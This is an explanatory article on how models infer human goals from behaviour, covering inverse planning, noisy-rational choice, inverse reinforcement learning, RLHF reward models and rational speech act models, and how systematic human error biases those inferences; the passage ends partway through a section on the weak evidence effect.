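# Do models that infer human goals from behaviour assume optimal reasoners, and what follows when people make systematic errors?

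## What does it mean to infer what people want from what they do?

Goal inference means working out what people want from what they do, say or choose. Cognitive scientists study it as an everyday human skill. Engineers try to build it into machines because it is often easier to watch a person, or offer them a choice between two options, than to write down what they want as a formula. Goals can't be observed directly, so inferring them from behaviour requires an assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. The usual assumption is that people pursue their goals optimally or nearly so.

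Several lines of research share that starting point. Inverse planning means inferring a person's goals and beliefs by working out which ones would have led a planner to act as the person did. Inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning version, uses observed behaviour to recover a reward function, which gives a number for how good each outcome is for the person. Some models of conversation treat a speaker's choice of words in the same way, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots, extends the idea to people's ratings. But many of people's mistakes lean in a consistent direction, so whether such a model recovers the right goal depends on how its designers allowed for error.

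### Running a model of behaviour backwards

The inference starts from a forward model, which gives the probability of each possible behaviour for a person with a given goal. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, turns the forward model around:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The term on the left, the posterior, is how likely a goal seems to the learner (the person or program drawing the inference) after seeing the behaviour. The last term, the prior, is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the learner multiplies the two terms on the right for each candidate goal, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The middle term is the human model, the learner's assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce behaviour, including any assumption about rationality.

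Suppose someone walks past café A towards café B, and the learner had thought the two goals equally likely. Someone who wants B would walk past A with probability 0.9, while someone who wants A would do so with probability 0.1, perhaps through absent-mindedness. Multiplying each probability by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 for B and 0.05 for A, so the posterior probability that the person wants B is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

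Now add one possibility. There is an even chance that the walker wrongly thinks café A is closed, in which case a person who wants A would also walk on with probability 0.9. The learner has three explanations to weigh:

| Explanation | Prior | Probability of walking on | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants B | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.450 | 0.64 |
| Wants A, thinks A is closed | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.32 |
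| Wants A, knows A is open | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

The walker has taken the same steps, and the prior for each goal is still one half. Changing only the human model has lowered the posterior for B from 0.9 to about 0.64.

Jacob Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning. A person travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed cannot explain the trip by a wish for a drink, so it infers another preference, such as a wish to go for a walk. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives a version in which a woman prefers a bakery inside a courtyard but does not realise that she could reach it through an unlocked building. She goes to a fast-food restaurant instead, and a learner that does not account for her ignorance infers that she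 likes the fast food better.

Each of these people acts sensibly on a false or incomplete picture of the world, so "rational" needs to be broken into parts. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) splits the human model into three stages: what a person can see from where they stand, what they come to believe given what they saw and what they believed before, and what they do given those beliefs and their desires. The full calculation multiplies the probabilities of the three stages by the prior. A designer can assume good reasoning at every stage or only at some. The first café calculation left out the belief stage, so it in effect assumed that the walker's beliefs were true.

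### The noisy-rational rule

The figures 0.9 and 0.1 came from nowhere in particular. A working model needs a rule that produces such numbers from the rewards at stake. The strictest rule would have people always take the best option, but then a single slip would rule out the true goal for good, since the human model would give that behaviour a probability of zero. Most researchers use a softer rule, noisy-rational or Boltzmann choice:

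P(a) ∝ exp(β × reward of a)

Here a is one of the available options and exp is the exponential function. The model assumes that people choose better options more often, with random slips, and the rationality parameter β sets how reliably they do so. When β is zero, every option is equally likely. As β grows, choices concentrate on the best option, and in the limit the person always chooses it. When the outcome is uncertain, expected reward replaces reward. Some versions use costs instead and put a minus sign before β. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the estimated cost of reaching the goal after a given action.

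Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of behaviour fit this one formula. A demonstration of a task is a choice among all the ways the person could have performed it. Switching a robot off is a choice between letting it carry on and stopping it, so the person who presses the button reveals that carrying on had the lower reward. But the learner often has to guess which options the person was choosing among, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference.

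With only two options the rule takes a form that recurs throughout the field. Write r(a) and r(b) for the two rewards. Then

P(a over b) = exp(β r(a)) / [exp(β r(a)) + exp(β r(b))]

Dividing the top and the bottom by exp(β r(a)) gives

P(a over b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β (r(a) − r(b)))]

This is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when the options are equally good. Statisticians know it as the Bradley–Terry model. In its original form, each item has a positive strength p, and the first item wins a comparison with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Setting p equal to exp(r) gives the logistic curve with β fixed at 1. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the Bradley–Terry model the canonical basis for a reward model, the network trained to predict which outputs human raters prefer. He also points out that adding the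 same constant to every score leaves every predicted choice unchanged.

If one option is better by one unit of reward, a person with β = 0.1 picks it about 52% of the time. With β = 1 the figure is 73%, and with β = 5 it is 99%. The walker's probability of 0.9 means that β multiplied by the reward difference is about 2.2. A careful chooser with a mild preference and a careless chooser with a strong one can both have that product, so we cannot tell them apart from their choices between a single pair of options.

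The learner therefore needs a value for β, and one that is too high makes it overconfident. Suppose a person has β = 1 but the learner assumes β = 5, with both goals equally likely at the start and one unit of reward between the two options. After one choice the learner is 99% sure which option the person prefers, but it will be wrong about 27% of the time. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds more generally that overestimating β is particularly harmful to reward inference, and that estimating β from the data helps to avoid this.

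The noisy-rational rule uses an exponential, rather than some other curve that rises with reward, partly for convenience, but there are also principled derivations. Jeon and colleagues give one, which considers a person who settles for getting, on average, within some margin of the best option. Among all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the noisy-rational rule has maximum entropy, meaning that it adds the least further structure. A wider margin gives a lower β. The derivation makes the rule a reasonable default for someone who knows how much people fall short but not in what ways, though it offers much less support once psychologists have identified those ways.

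### Random and systematic error

Systematic errors lean in one direction, so unlike random errors, they do not average out with more data. The noisy-rational rule accounts only for random errors. For any β above zero, it makes the best option the most probable one, so it cannot represent a person who usually picks the worse of two options. A learner using this rule can only infer that such a person prefers the worse option.

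Suppose, in the café example, that the walker wants A and the learner watches every morning. If the walker knows that A is open but slips one morning in ten, the learner may be misled on the first day, but later visits to A soon correct the error. If the walker persistently believes that A is closed, the walker passes it nine mornings in ten. Under the simple human model, each pass multiplies the odds in favour of B by nine. Three in a row take even odds to 729 to 1, leaving the learner more than 99.8% sure, wrongly, that the walker wants B.

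A learner that allows for a lasting false belief does better because it avoids false confidence. After the same three mornings, its posterior for B is about 0.67. More mornings of the same sort can never raise it above two-thirds, because "wants B" and "wants A but thinks it closed" predict exactly the same walks. The relative probability of those two explanations therefore stays where the priors set it. To find the right answer, the learner would need another kind of evidence, such as the walker asking when A will reopen.

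People's documented departures from optimal choice are mostly systematic. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) list framing effects (people choose differently when the same options are described differently), loss aversion (a loss weighs more than an equal gain), anchoring on an initial figure, and misjudging high and low probabilities. They conclude that noise around optimal choice is not enough to explain how people fall short of it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, likewise argues that "humans are not rational agents with some noise on top." He adds that if a learner is meant to do better than the people it watches, its model of their errors matters most, because that model determines which parts of their behaviour it keeps and which it discards.

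It is less settled how much damage the simple rule does in practice. The 2022 work on rationality levels also found that a noisy-rational model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases, and that this improves the inferred reward. Learning β plausibly limits the damage because a lower β makes the learner treat each choice as weaker evidence, so it becomes confident more slowly, even when it is wrong. In the café example, however, any β above zero still pushes the simple learner towards B, and a lower β only slows this down.

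*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) makes the stronger claim that if the noisy-rational rule cannot explain what people do when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from behaviour alone. This seems too strong, because a human model may mispredict details and still rank the candidate goals correctly. Still, the claim rests on a good check, in which researchers give people a known goal and test whether the model predicts what they do before using it to infer unknown goals.

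### Actor, observer and rater

A claim that people are rational, or that a model assumes they are, can be about people in three different roles. The actor is the person whose behaviour is the evidence, like the walker in the street. The observer interprets that behaviour. The rater judges something they are shown, such as which of two chatbot answers is better. The same formula can describe all three, so it is easy to apply a finding about one to another without noticing.

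In the study by Baker and colleagues, participants watched a figure move around a simple map and judged what it wanted and believed. The researchers chose β to fit those judgements, so it describes how reliable an actor seems to observers, not how reliably anyone acts. A model of this type can match observers very closely even when the observers are mistaken about actors.

There is some evidence that people assume others choose more rationally than they really do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) brings together two earlier sets of human data. In the first, participants chose between gambles. Across 9,831 problems, the share picking each gamble had a correlation of only 0.48 with the choice that maximises expected value (the average payoff, weighted by probability). In the second, participants saw 47 choices that someone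 else had made among sets of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with those of models that infer preferences by assuming a noisy-rational chooser, who is more likely to pick options they value more. When the items were electric shocks, the correlation was still at least 0.90.

The gap between 0.48 and 0.98 overstates the contrast, partly because the tasks differ. The first figure compares the share of people choosing a gamble with an all-or-nothing prediction, so random slips alone would pull it below 1. A cautious person who turns down a risky gamble with a higher average payoff also has not necessarily made a mistake. A fairer comparison uses the same task for choosing and predicting. Liu and colleagues cite one, by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006), in which people predicted that others would choose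 between gambles in a more risk-neutral way than they did themselves. This also suggests that people expect others to be more rational, in this narrow sense, than people are.

The reliability of people's ratings needs its own evidence. Choosing lunch requires knowing what one likes, but choosing the better of two medical answers also requires knowing which is true, and someone who reliably picks a lunch they like may be easily misled about medicine. Yet the usual model of ratings keeps the same formula, with a single fixed β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this treats every departure from a rater's real preferences as uniform random noise. If raters share a bias, collecting more ratings will only increase the learner's confidence in the biased conclusion, as observing more mornings did in the café example.

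## How rational do inverse-planning models take people to be?

Inverse-planning models treat people as nearly ideal planners who may lack information or start out with false beliefs. Apart from random slips, the people in these models draw the right conclusions from what they see and choose sensible actions. Psychologists developed the models to explain how observers interpret other people, and most of the evidence for them comes from comparing their output with observers' judgements.

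### Inferring a goal from a path

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze towards one of three marked goals, A, B and C. The maze was a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. A cover story described the dots as intelligent aliens that could not cross walls but could use gaps. Each of the 99 animations paused partway along the path, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

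In the model, a step to a neighbouring square costs 1, a diagonal step costs √2, and standing still costs 1. Costs stop at the goal. For each candidate goal, the model calculates the expected cost of getting there after each possible move, using dynamic programming, which works out the cost from each square using the costs from its neighbours. The noisy-rational rule then turns these costs into probabilities for each move, and Bayes' rule uses those probabilities to compare the goals.

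As an invented example, suppose the dot reaches a fork where it can go through the gap or around the wall. If it is heading for B, going through costs 8 and going around costs 11. If it is heading for A, both routes cost the same. With β = 0.5, a dot heading for B goes around with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × 3)), or about 0.18, while a dot heading for A does so with probability 0.5. If A and B were equally likely beforehand and the dot goes around, the posterior probability of A is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.18), or about 0.73. With β = 2, it would be above 0.99.

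Participants reasoned similarly. After the dot had gone around a wall with a gap in it, they rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when the dot's latest moves fit both goals equally well.

A version of the model with a single fixed goal had a correlation of 0.82 with participants' ratings. A version in which the goal could change along the way reached 0.97, and one that allowed a subgoal, such as an errand on the way, reached 0.93. A crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did almost as well as the best model, at 0.96. Its errors came mainly in clips where the earlier part of the path mattered.

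Two further experiments distinguished the models more clearly. In one, 16 participants saw a longer path and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model scored 0.95, compared with 0.57 for the fixed-goal model. In the other, 23 participants watched complete trips and predicted the route from a new starting point. The subgoal model did best, at 0.96, while the changing-goal model scored 0.54.

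In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with β = 0.5 and the changing-goal model with β = 2, although the clips and ratings were the same. A model that cannot represent a change of mind has to treat a sudden turn as a slip, so it needs a lower β, which means a noisier actor. The fitted β therefore partly reflects how much behaviour the model cannot otherwise explain, and is not a direct measure of observers' beliefs about how carefully people act.

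An inverse-planning model can also explain too much. Baker and colleagues point out that a long enough list of subgoals would fit any path, however erratic, so their model gives complicated goals a lower prior probability. As a result, a detour is good evidence of a subgoal only if it is large, or if paths from different starting points detour through the same place.

### Inferring beliefs and desires together

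In the maze model, the actor can see everything, so their beliefs always match the layout. Baker and colleagues dropped this assumption in their 2017 study. In its main example, a student leaves an office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. The Korean truck is in the near spot, in plain view, and the Lebanese truck is in the far spot, behind a building. The student walks past the Korean truck, goes around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and returns to the Korean one.

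Passing the Korean truck suggests that the student hopes to find something better, either the Lebanese truck or the Mexican one. Turning back rules out the Lebanese truck, because a student who preferred it to the Korean one would have carried on. That leaves the Mexican truck as the reason for the detour, even though it never appears in the animation. The 16 participants in this experiment likewise judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot.

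A simplified version of the student's decision shows why an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together. Let p be the probability that the student gives to the Mexican truck being there, and let the gain be how much better it would be than the Korean truck, after allowing for the walk. Once we know that the student likes Lebanese food least, the detour makes sense if

p × gain > cost of the detour

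If the detour lowers utility by 2 units, a gain of 10 justifies it when the probability of the gain, p, is above 0.2, while a gain of 3 requires p to be above about 0.67. Someone who strongly wants the gain but doubts they will get it can therefore take the same walk as someone who wants it only mildly but is confident of getting it. The model assigns a probability to each combination of belief and desire.

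The researchers tested the model against participants' ratings in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people watched someone search for the best open food cart and inferred where three hidden carts were. The table shows the correlations for the full model, two versions with a part removed, and a rule based only on how the actor moved.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations of hidden carts |
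|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Actor's beliefs always true | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing either part spoils the inferences about beliefs and worsens those about desires. The movement rule does as well as the full model on beliefs but much worse on the other two measures, and the researchers had to fit it separately to each experiment.

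The figure of 0.91 for desires reflects how well the model captured differences in ratings between types of path. The 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "goes around the building and comes back". Once the researchers controlled for type, the model's predictions had no detectable relationship with the desire ratings, which varied little within each type. For beliefs, a modest relationship remained, with a partial correlation of 0.28.

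Observers seem to expect people to be sensible about putting effort into getting information, such as by walking around a building to look. In *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)*, Aboody and Jara-Ettinger (2020) showed 40 adults an explorer deciding whether to collect a map before searching an island for treasure. Participants judged how much the explorer already knew and how much the explorer thought the map would reveal.

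An explorer who ignores a map within easy reach probably knows where the treasure is, or thinks the map is useless. One who ignores a map that is hard to reach may have no idea where the treasure is but think the map isn't worth the effort. Participants' judgements had a correlation of 0.86 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.93) with a model in which explorers rationally weigh the information they would gain against the effort of getting it. The model therefore assumes that people are rational in deciding whether to get information, as well as in using it. An observer who reasons this way could mistake an overconfident explorer, who skips an easily reached map without knowing where to dig, for a well-informed one.

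### Which mistakes the models allow

The maze and food-truck models make the following assumptions about the actor.

| Part of the model | Maze model (2009) | Food-truck model (2017) | Mistakes left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Sees the whole maze | Sees everything in the line of sight | Overlooking something in plain view |
| Believing | Beliefs match the maze | Starts with true or false beliefs, then updates them correctly by Bayes' rule | Ignoring or misreading evidence |
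| Understanding the world | Knows the same walls, moves and costs as the observer | Knows the same map and possible truck locations as the observer | Misunderstanding how the world works |
| Planning | Works out the cheapest route | Weighs rewards against costs, allowing for uncertainty | Looking only a few steps ahead |
| Acting | Makes random slips, set by β | Makes random slips, set by β | Making the same wrong choice repeatedly |

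The food-truck model thus allows for ignorance and for false beliefs that come from not having seen something. The student who expects the Mexican truck is wrong, but has reasoned well from the information available. The model gives zero probability to a different kind of mistake, in which a student sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot and still believes that the Mexican one is parked there, because seeing the spot rules that belief out.

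Errors of reasoning can also be a matter of degree. Suppose the student had thought the chances even, then sees smoke behind the building, which is twice as likely if the Mexican truck is there. Bayes' rule raises p from one half to two-thirds. A student who instead becomes certain will make a detour costing 2 units for any gain above 2. An observer who sees the detour and assumes correct updating will put p at two-thirds and conclude that the gain must be above 3, mistaking the student's overconfidence for a stronger liking for Mexican food.

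One way around this is to treat the overconfident belief as the student's starting belief, which the model leaves open. That may describe a single walk well enough, but it doesn't explain how the student formed the belief or predict when they will repeat the mistake. Gurney and Marsella (2026) make a related criticism in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, arguing that Bayesian models of this kind generally take beliefs as given and produce false ones by limiting what a person can see.

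In Gurney and Marsella's example, a trusted friend tells Sam that a bag contains popcorn, and Sam then sees that it is labelled "chocolate". What Sam believes depends on what she learned, the order in which she learned it, and how much she trusts each source. Their criticism is a little too broad for the food-truck model, which updates beliefs from what the actor sees. It applies better to where the starting belief came from and to evidence such as hearsay. As an alternative, they formally specify how such beliefs arise, but leave the predictions to be tested in experiments.

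A model may also wrongly assume that a person shares its representation of the world. Rane and colleagues tested a maze version of their bakery example, in which some simulated people did not realise that they could walk through the lighter squares in certain blocks. In one set of three mazes, such a person could reach their preferred goal only once and settled for the other goal twice. A learner that assumed the person understood the mazes confidently inferred the wrong preference. A learner that also considered that the person might misunderstand the mazes inferred the preference correctly.

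When the researchers gave 100 people the same task, the participants' judgements were much closer to those of the second learner. Observers can evidently allow for someone who misunderstands a maze. But even the second learner assumes that people plan well within their simplified picture of the maze.

### What recent models still assume

Newer models cover a wider range of behaviour while keeping most of these assumptions. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, extend inverse planning to things that two people do together. In one of their stories a pair at a food truck can share a burrito by biting from it in turn, or can fetch a knife and divide it. The model values each option as its reward minus the physical effort and the social discomfort. It calculates discomfort as

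discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Risk measures how much the act exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ sets how quickly discomfort falls as intimacy rises. Sharing bites is therefore more uncomfortable for new acquaintances than for a couple, so seeing two people do it is evidence that they are close. The evidence is weaker if they are very hungry or the knife is far away, since either would also explain the choice.

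Across six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with how people changed their judgements after learning what the pair did. These correlations are based on averages over 16 stories, which hide much of the variation between stories and people. The comparison with a version of the model that left out discomfort is more informative, because that version's inferences about desire hardly changed with the pair's relationship.

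Including discomfort in the model changes which actions count as mistakes. If someone walks the long way around a crowded room to avoid squeezing past strangers, the walk looks careless under a model that counts only distance, but sensible under one that also counts discomfort. This is an improvement when the discomfort is real, but assuming discomfort that the person doesn't feel could make a genuine mistake look sensible too.

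The model still uses the noisy-rational rule. It also treats the pair as a single planner and assumes that both people know how close they are. A person who misjudges a friendship, or who goes along with something reluctantly, doesn't fit these assumptions. Chen and colleagues suggest that modelling such cases may require separate beliefs for each person.

*Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (Ying, Hillel and colleagues, 2025) examines which of an actor's many beliefs observers choose to mention. In the study, 41 participants watched a player search boxes for keys, then ranked three statements about what the player believed. The model again assumes a noisy-rational actor who correctly rules out whatever their observations contradict. The participants' rankings correlated poorly with the probability that a statement was true (0.36) and much better with a measure of how far the belief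 caused the player's actions (0.81).

In one scenario, the assumption of a rational player led the model to disagree with participants. The player walked to a distant box, although another was closer to both the player and the goal. According to one statement, the player believed a red key was in one box or the other. The model gave this statement a low score because a rational player who believed it would have checked the nearer box first. Participants ranked it higher. Ying and colleagues suggest that participants may have accepted an inefficient search order or understood the "or" in the statement differently. They also suggest building bounded rationality into the model, which means assuming that people act as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow.

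### The same idea in machine learning

Inverse reinforcement learning began with the stricter assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to recover a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They intended this to be used for teaching a machine a skill by example and for finding out what reward a natural system is optimising.

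Here "optimal" has an exact meaning. Let π(s) be the action that the actor takes in state s, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Let V(s′) be the total future reward the actor can expect from s′ onwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. A reward function can explain the behaviour only if, for every state s and every alternative action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

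where each sum runs over the possible next states s′. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition from the standard definition of optimal behaviour. The reward for the current state does not appear because it is the same whichever action the actor takes. In words, no other action may lead to a better expected future than the one the actor took.

Many reward functions can pass this test. One that gives zero everywhere always does, since both sides are then zero. More seriously, the true reward function can fail when people make mistakes. If a driver wants to get home quickly but always misses a shortcut, a reward for getting home quickly makes the shortcut better than the road taken, so the learner has to reject it. Every reward function that passes makes the driver's usual road at least as good as the shortcut.

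In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) relaxed the requirement that people act optimally, because they were modelling real driving and navigation, where the data are "inherently noisy and imperfect". Their method gives every possible route a probability, so an occasional wrong turn no longer rules out the true reward. When each action has a predictable result, a route's probability is proportional to exp(total reward of the route), which is the noisy-rational rule applied to whole routes. A route with one unit less reward than the best is about 37% as likely as the best, and a route with two units less is about 14% as likely.

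The method can also infer a driver's destination from part of a journey, much as participants did with the dot in the maze. But like other noisy-rational models, it would infer that a driver who misses a shortcut every day dislikes it.

Rane and colleagues write that almost all inverse reinforcement learning methods falsely assume optimal or noisily optimal planning. A few researchers have instead modelled planners that make mistakes.

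### Do people act rationally, or do observers just expect them to?

Cognitive scientists and engineers use very similar equations but make different assumptions. A psychologist modelling observers assumes that they expect other people to act rationally, whereas an engineer who wants to learn someone's goals assumes that the person's behaviour fits the model. The experiments on observers support only the psychologist's assumption.

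The researchers designed the paths in the maze and food-truck studies themselves, just as Chen and colleagues wrote the stories about couples and coworkers. The paths therefore don't show how real people behave, and the correlation of 0.97 in the first maze experiment would be just as high if real people wandered through mazes at random.

In 2009 Baker and colleagues suggested that people may be close to optimal at finding their way around, in which case observers are right to expect it. They also suggested that observers may rely on a simplified picture of behaviour, as people do when they predict how objects move. In 2017 Baker and colleagues proposed that people may extend an expectation of near-optimal planning from walking towards food, where it works, to settings where others plan badly. Observers may also misjudge what other people know.

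Even the claim about observers is limited, because the researchers left five of their 78 food-truck scenarios out of the analysis on the grounds that no rational actor would have behaved that way. The reported fit therefore doesn't cover how observers interpret behaviour that seems senseless. These studies also compared their models mainly with simpler rules and with models that had parts removed. A model in which observers expect particular mistakes might have fitted as well or better, and the results with the unnoticed openings and the distant box give some reason to try one.

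In 2009, Baker and colleagues proposed an experiment to find out whether people understand others through a theory of rational action or by imagining what they would do themselves. Researchers would measure how observers plan in a given setting, then test whether those plans predict how the same observers interpret other people's actions there. If observers imagine what they would do themselves, those who tend to miss shortcuts should be less inclined to think that someone else who misses one is avoiding it on purpose.

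## How rational do models of speakers and listeners take people to be?

People's words, like their movements, are evidence of what they think and want. Rational speech act (RSA) models assume that speakers choose words to inform their listeners, with random slips, and that listeners interpret words by reasoning about such speakers. Someone walking to a food truck only needs to know about the trucks, but a speaker also needs a correct idea of what the listener knows.

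### From literal meaning to intended meaning

*A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains the three layers of an RSA model with a small game. A speaker has to point out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, using a single word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The first layer is an imaginary literal listener, who rules out the objects that a word doesn't fit and does nothing more:

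L₀(object | word) ∝ P(object) × (1 if the word is true of the object, 0 if not)

If the objects are equally likely beforehand, "blue" leaves this listener evenly split between the two blue objects, while "circle" leaves no doubt.

The second layer is a speaker who chooses words by their effect on the literal listener:

S₁(word | object) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(object | word) − cost of word])

This is the noisy-rational rule again, with α as the rationality parameter. A word's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gives the right object, minus the effort of saying the word. When all words take the same effort, the speaker chooses them in proportion to L₀ raised to the power α. With α = 1, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" twice as often as "blue", because "circle" is twice as likely to make the literal listener pick it. For the blue square, "blue" and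 "square" work equally well, so the speaker uses each half the time.

The third layer is a pragmatic listener, who applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L₁(object | word) ∝ P(object) × S₁(word | object)

Suppose the speaker says "blue". With α = 1, a speaker would say this with probability 1/2 if they meant the blue square and 1/3 if they meant the blue circle, so the posterior for the blue square is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6. The square is more likely because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". For other values of α, the posterior is (1 + 2^α) / (3 + 2^α).

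| α | Chance of saying "blue" for the blue circle | Listener's probability for the blue square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

The top row describes a speaker who picks a true word at random. If the real speaker does this, the probability of the blue square is 0.5, so a listener who assumes α = 4 will be 89% sure of it but right only half the time.

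A listener can also go wrong by not knowing which words the speaker finds hard to produce. Suppose the speaker is learning English and finds "circle" harder to produce than the other words, by 0.69 units (the logarithm of 2). That cancels the advantage of "circle" over "blue", so the speaker uses the two words equally often for the blue circle. A listener who knows about the difficulty and hears "blue" should give the square a probability of 0.5, whatever the value of α. A listener who doesn't know about it will take "blue" as a hint that the speaker means the square.

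### How closely the predictions match people

*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) tested the model on 745 people online. Each person saw one set of three objects and divided a bet of 100 among the possible answers. One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another 263 were told that a speaker had said a word such as "blue", and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 also bet on the object, but were told only that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Their bets measured how much each object stood out and gave the researchers a prior.

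The model's predictions for speakers had a correlation of 0.98 with the average bets. For listeners, the prior alone had a correlation of only 0.19, but combining it with the model of the speaker raised this to 0.99. Part of that fit was easy to achieve, because any model that includes the meaning of "green" will predict that nobody bets on a blue object after hearing it. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation was 0.87, which is still high, especially since Frank and Goodman fixed α at 1 and gave all words the same cost instead of tuning either to the data.

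Unlike the maze and food-truck studies, this one collected evidence about both speakers and listeners, although the speakers were only imagining a conversation. Its weakness is that it relied on averages. An average bet of 60 on the blue square could mean that everyone was 60% sure, or that one person in five was certain and the rest each split their bets evenly, in which case α = 1 would describe none of them.

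The reasoning can also go beyond three layers, with a speaker who anticipates the pragmatic listener, a listener who anticipates that speaker, and so on. With α = 1, one extra round raises the probability of the blue square from 0.60 to 0.64. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, compared different depths using listeners' choices from an earlier online game. The standard model fit best with α = 0.9 and a single round, with a correlation of 0.98, and fit worse when the reasoning was deep.

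An α of 0.9 is a modest standard of rationality. In the game with the blue objects, a speaker with this α would use the vaguer word for the blue circle about 35% of the time. On average, then, people seem to expect speakers to be helpful but far from perfect.

### What speakers need to know about listeners

In the basic model, the speaker knows which object they mean, sees the same objects as the listener and gives words the same meanings. The speaker weighs every available word and correctly predicts how a literal listener would take it. The pragmatic listener assumes that the speaker has done all this. The speaker underestimates the pragmatic listener by treating them as literal, but is never wrong about what the listener can see.

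Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Scontras and colleagues describe a version for speakers with incomplete knowledge, in which the speaker averages a word's reward over the possibilities they haven't ruled out. In their example, someone sees an empty plate with pizza crumbs on John's desk and reports that John ate some of the pizza. If the speaker also looked in the pizza box, "some" suggests that John didn't eat it all. If the speaker saw only the plate, "some" is much weaker evidence of this, because the speaker had no grounds for saying "all". Like the food-truck model, this version allows for ignorance but still assumes that people draw the right conclusions from what they have seen.

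A listener can also infer a speaker's beliefs from their words. Suppose a listener can see a blue mug and a white mug, and the speaker, who wants the blue one, asks for "the mug". A speaker who knew about both mugs would find "the blue mug" twice as effective as "the mug", while one who knew only about the blue mug would find the two phrases equally effective. If both phrases take the same effort to say and the listener starts with even odds, the calculation is the same as for the blue square. The probability that the speaker doesn't know about the white mug is 0.6 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 4.

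In *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021) found that people make graded inferences about a speaker's mental state from simple phrases that pick out an object. Participants' judgements matched the predictions of a computational model. Participants also adjusted their inferences after briefly hearing how a particular speaker talked. This makes sense because leaving out a colour is more informative when the speaker usually mentions colours.

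As with the maze studies, these results don't show that the interpretations are right. Someone who knows about both mugs, but forgets that the listener can't tell which one they want, would also ask for "the mug". The listener would then mistake this oversight for ignorance about the mugs.

Listeners do not trust every speaker's choice of words equally. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, review a study by Grodner and Sedivy (2011) in which participants followed instructions such as "pick up the tall cup". Listeners normally look at the tall cup sooner if a short cup is also in view, because "tall" then distinguishes the two. They showed no sign of this when the speaker mislabelled objects and the experimenters had said that the speaker had an impairment affecting language and social skills. People can evidently stop assuming that a speaker is rational when they have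 a reason to, though the reason in this study was obvious.

### When people reason to different depths

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, found a split between listeners that would not be visible in an average. In their game, two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the average length is above 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is below. Each contestant shows the judge one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick each contestant would show from a sample set, then played the judge.

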